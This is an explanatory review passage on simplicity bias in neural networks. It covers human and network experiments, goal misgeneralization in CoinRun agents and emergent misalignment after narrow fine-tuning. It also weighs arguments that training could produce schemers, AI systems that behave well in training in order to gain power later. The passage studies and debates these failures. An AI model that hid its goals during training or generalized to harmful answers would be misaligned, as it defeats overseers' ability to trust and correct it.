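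Preferring the simpler shape can be correct here. Suppose a dot is equally far from a point and from the middle of a line that is four standard deviations long, where the standard deviation measures how widely the dots scatter. The nearest place on the line explains the dot as well as the point does, but most places on the line are farther away and explain it less well. Averaged over the whole line, the probability of seeing the dot is about 60% of what it is for the point, so the point is the more likely source, with a probability of 63%.

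The preference for simplicity here comes from considering every possible location. Someone who saved effort by considering only the nearest location would have no preference. This is another reason to distinguish a preference for simple answers from a method that ignores information.

The researchers measured how strongly people took account of four aspects of a shape's complexity. In the table, the ideal value is 1 when the task is to find the source of the dots and 0 when the task is to pick the nearest shape. About 200 people did each task.

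| Aspect of complexity | People asked for the source | People asked for the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions (a line has more than a point) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Whether the best location is at the end of a shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| How the shape curves near the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Length of the shape | 0.23 | 0.19 |

People kept much of their preference for simpler shapes when it could only make their answers worse. Networks trained to find the source came close to the ideal values for that task, while networks trained to pick the nearest shape had almost no such preference.

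This does not show that the networks lacked simplicity bias in the sense of the first premise. "Pick the nearest shape" may well be a simpler function than one that averages over every possible location, and the experiment measured only which shapes the networks chose, not the complexity of their functions. The comparison was also uneven, because the networks trained extensively on each task, while people had instructions and a short practice session. A reviewer of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* noted that it used only four pairs of shapes. The authors replied that two of the four aspects varied from trial to trial, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing.

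### Heuristics from a limit on description length

Networks can also discover heuristics if something makes complicated strategies costly. Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained a recurrent network, which processes examples one after another, on many small problems. In each problem it had to choose between two options described by four numerical cues, and it had ten trials to learn how to weigh them. The researchers then added a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the network's own weights:

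$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \beta \times \text{description length}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The network's strategy depended on the information available about the cues. When the cues always came in order of importance, the network relied on a single cue, much like take-the-best. When the direction of every cue was known, it weighted the cues equally, like tallying. With neither kind of information, it used different weights for different cues.

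Without the penalty, the network tended somewhat towards these heuristics in the first few trials but moved away from them as it saw more examples. Training on a particular environment was therefore not enough to produce them consistently without a limit on resources. This makes the result an accuracy-effort trade-off and not a less-is-more effect, because the network loses some accuracy in return for a shorter description.

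Ordinary training has no explicit penalty of this kind, though according to the compression account it behaves roughly as if it did. But the network of Binz and colleagues also depended on the order of the cues to identify the best one. In the calculation with two cues, gradient descent has no such information and starts with the strong cue, which is the less valid one.

Effort also seems to affect which rules people use. Binz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that people rely on one-reason rules mostly when looking up a cue takes money, time or memory. In most studies where information was free, people combined several cues. In one experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, 72% of people used take-the-best when they had to keep other things in mind, compared with 56% when they did not.

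As an exception, the new model predicts that people who know the ranking or the directions of the cues should use heuristics even when information is free. To test this, the researchers had 28 students predict the winners of contests between aliens, with the cues listed in order of importance. The students were right 68% of the time, about as often as a rule that uses only the top cue and less often than an ideal learner. In this and two further experiments, most people used the heuristic the model predicted for the information they had.

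## What the bias implies for trained agents and their goals

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It chooses actions in an environment such as a video game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The trained agent often appears to pursue a goal. A preference for simple functions could therefore affect both how well the agent acts and which goal it appears to pursue.

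### A network designed to favour simple functions

Larger networks often do worse in reinforcement learning. The data change as the agent's behaviour changes, and a large network can overfit to its early experience. *SimBa* enlarged an ordinary network from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, and it became worse at controlling simulated humanoids. The SimBa network, designed to have a stronger simplicity bias, improved as it grew.

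Like Teney and colleagues, they measured the bias by the average frequency of the functions that networks compute with random weights. A lower average frequency gives a higher simplicity score.

They then compared agents on hard tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Replacing the ordinary network with SimBa raised the average total reward per episode by 570 points for the learning algorithm SAC, 480 for DDPG and 170 for TD-MPC2. They consider a method that stays below 300 points to have learned nothing meaningful. They describe the gains as better sample efficiency, or learning more from the same amount of experience. The two TD-MPC2 networks had the same number of weights, so size can't explain that gain.

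Whether simplicity explains the gains is less certain. Across 12 architectures of almost equal size, the simplicity score correlated with average return at 0.54, or at 0.79 among those that standardise their inputs, giving each input the same average and spread. When the researchers removed this step from SimBa, the simplicity score rose but the agents did much worse. They suspect their score doesn't capture the benefit of standardising because it uses evenly spread inputs. Standardising may also help by weakening the preference for strong features, as in the example with two cues, whereas the score measures only the preference for smooth functions.

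SimBa may also help by keeping the network trainable. The ordinary networks had more units that hardly responded to anything, a sign that a network is losing its ability to adapt. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) improved on SimBa and attributed the improvement to keeping the sizes of its weights, features and gradients stable. Their version averaged a normalised score of 0.848 over 57 tasks, compared with 0.818 for the most computationally intensive version of SimBa.

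### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

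Running to the right earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, so which goal the agent learned depended on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues suggest that unintended goals may be easier to learn because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Both reasons could apply here, because an agent can run right without recognising a coin and can make progress to the right at almost every step. But the researchers did not measure how simple either goal was.

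It is also unclear whether such an agent has a single measurable goal. These agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers let agents pass through this wall, the agents kept running right all 114 times they reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

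Later work reproduced the main result. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that cycled through three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%, so an agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up more than half the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins were spread across the rightmost 20% of the training levels, agents learned to go for the coin wherever it was.

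In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The Waterbirds network still relied on the background even though 5% of its training images were exceptions, perhaps because it could memorise them. CoinRun, by contrast, uses a program to generate its levels, which can supply many more exceptions.

Including a few training levels that separate the intended goal from an unwanted one may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the coin is somewhere other than the far right in 1% of the training levels. An agent that ignores the coin and goes to the far right then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may leave its behaviour uncorrected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek,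 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the paper's experiments, such methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they sometimes failed. The proof deliberately leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that an unwanted goal can survive training but not that training is likely to produce one.

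### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which is consistent with a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a less meaningful cause. The agents receive the red, green and blue parts of a picture separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green part. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. In a version with plain black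 backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to measuring an inductive bias over goals. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, sometimes followed by a second object, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in new mazes. A single score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences.

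In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature, which resembles gradient starvation.

Brown and Young's model gives each feature a saliency $s$, which determines how fast an agent learns to value it. In a simplified version where features don't affect one another and all values start at zero, an object that shares only its shape with the training object receives this fraction of the training object's value:

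$$\frac{s_{\text{shape}}^2}{s_{\text{shape}}^2 + s_{\text{colour}}^2}$$

If shape is twice as salient as colour, an object that shares only the shape receives 80%, and one that shares only the colour receives 20%. The saliencies are squared for the same reason as the scales in the two-cue calculation.

A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two, so the saliencies do more than describe the behaviour used to estimate them. But they cover only ten colours and shapes, and the researchers trained each agent with a single random seed. The large number of training sequences partly makes up for using one seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much a seed can matter.

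### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Language models can also learn something broader than their training data require. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it misbehave on other subjects too (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). Experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected.

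In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on medicine, finance or sports and then gave them prompts on other subjects. The models trained on medicine gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

The effect can be stronger in reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject reversed its preferences in seven other subjects. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind made the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers more alike, but only harmful data reversed its preferences.

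Simplicity may explain why a model trained to give harmful answers about medicine can start giving them on other subjects. "Give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about medicine and good answers about everything else". If every training example is about medicine, the longer rule fits no better, so the compression account predicts that the model will learn the shorter one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites earlier work in which general misalignment was much easier to achieve than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. That result would be expected if the general solution is simpler, but efficiency and stability do not measure description length.

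The explanation is incomplete, because roughly 70% of the answers on other subjects were not misaligned, so the models had evidently not simply learned to give harmful answers everywhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also warns that claims about which data cause more misalignment are often made without accounting for basic training settings, such as the learning rate.

### The argument from simplicity

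Some researchers worry that simplicity bias could give much more capable systems unwanted goals. The argument has three premises:

1. Among the functions that earn high reward, training favours simple ones.
2. A system with a simpler goal computes a simpler function.
3. Some unwanted goals are simpler than the intended goal.

If all three are true, training favours those unwanted goals over the intended one.

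In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies this to schemers, which are AI systems that would behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many long-term goals could give a system a reason to scheme, so a schemer's goal could be very simple, whereas the intended goal has to match what the designers want, however complicated that is. Carlsmith finds this argument considerably less persuasive than the counting argument discussed below, partly because the benefits of a simpler goal seem "quite small" to him.

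The strength of the bias determines whether a small gain in simplicity matters. If the prior halves with every extra bit, a goal ten bits shorter gets about 1,000 times as much weight, however long the rest of the function is. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this prior in networks with seven binary inputs, but no experiment has found it for the goals of large models.

The second premise is doubtful because a goal is only part of the function. A schemer also has to work out that behaving well in training serves its goal, and this reasoning could take more bits to describe than the simple goal saves. The third premise depends on what the network has already learned. A model pretrained on human writing may need few extra bits to represent a goal such as being helpful, even if describing that goal from scratch would take many.

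### Counting goals

*counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of a counting argument. If there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Here, the Xs are goals that would lead a system to scheme. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of this argument.

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict overfitting. Most functions that fit a training set fail on new examples, yet trained networks often do well on them, so the number of possible functions is a poor guide to what training will produce.

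The objection is convincing against a strict counting argument, in which all goals are equally likely. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its prior probability, about 1,000 unwanted goals, each ten bits longer than the intended one, would together be only as likely as the intended goal. A looser version of the argument is only that many goals lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves some weight unless there is a reason to rule it out. Critics consider this weak evidence too, because equally loose reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting.

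Defenders of the counting argument reply that overfitting was a real problem until people found ways to prevent it. They add that nobody has yet found equivalent methods for scheming, and that developers may not get many chances to learn from failure. The reply is partly right, because early stopping and weight decay do reduce overfitting. But large networks often predict well even without an explicit penalty for complexity, so deliberate remedies can't fully explain why they avoid overfitting.

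The comparison with overfitting has another weakness. The CoinRun agents did well on levels like those in training and failed only when the coin was moved, so an inductive bias that prevents overfitting can still lead to an unwanted goal. However, the agents' apparent goal was closely tied to reward in training, and a small number of randomly placed coins made it much less common, which supports Belrose and Pope's point that training is not like drawing a goal at random.

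### The missing measure of simplicity for goals

The simplicity argument and the counting argument partly conflict. There are few short descriptions and many long ones, so most of the goals in the counting argument must have long descriptions. A strong preference for simple goals would give those goals less weight. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly a goal's weight falls as its description gets longer, and no experiment has measured this.

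Belrose and Pope can argue that counting is unreliable without such a measure, but they would need one to argue that training will favour the intended goal, because the preference that prevents overfitting might favour a different goal. Langosco and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization uses a prior over possible goals, and they acknowledge that a useful prior is generally "hard to define".

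The length of a goal in English is a poor measure of how easily a network can learn it. "Get the coin" is about as short as "go to the right", but a network may learn one more easily than the other. A better test would estimate the description length of each goal separately, for example by prequential coding, then train agents in an environment where both goals earn reward and see whether they learn the shorter one. Marty and colleagues did this for the colours and shapes of digits. Brown and Young's saliencies are the nearest equivalent for goals, but they come from the agents' choices rather than an independent measure of simplicity.
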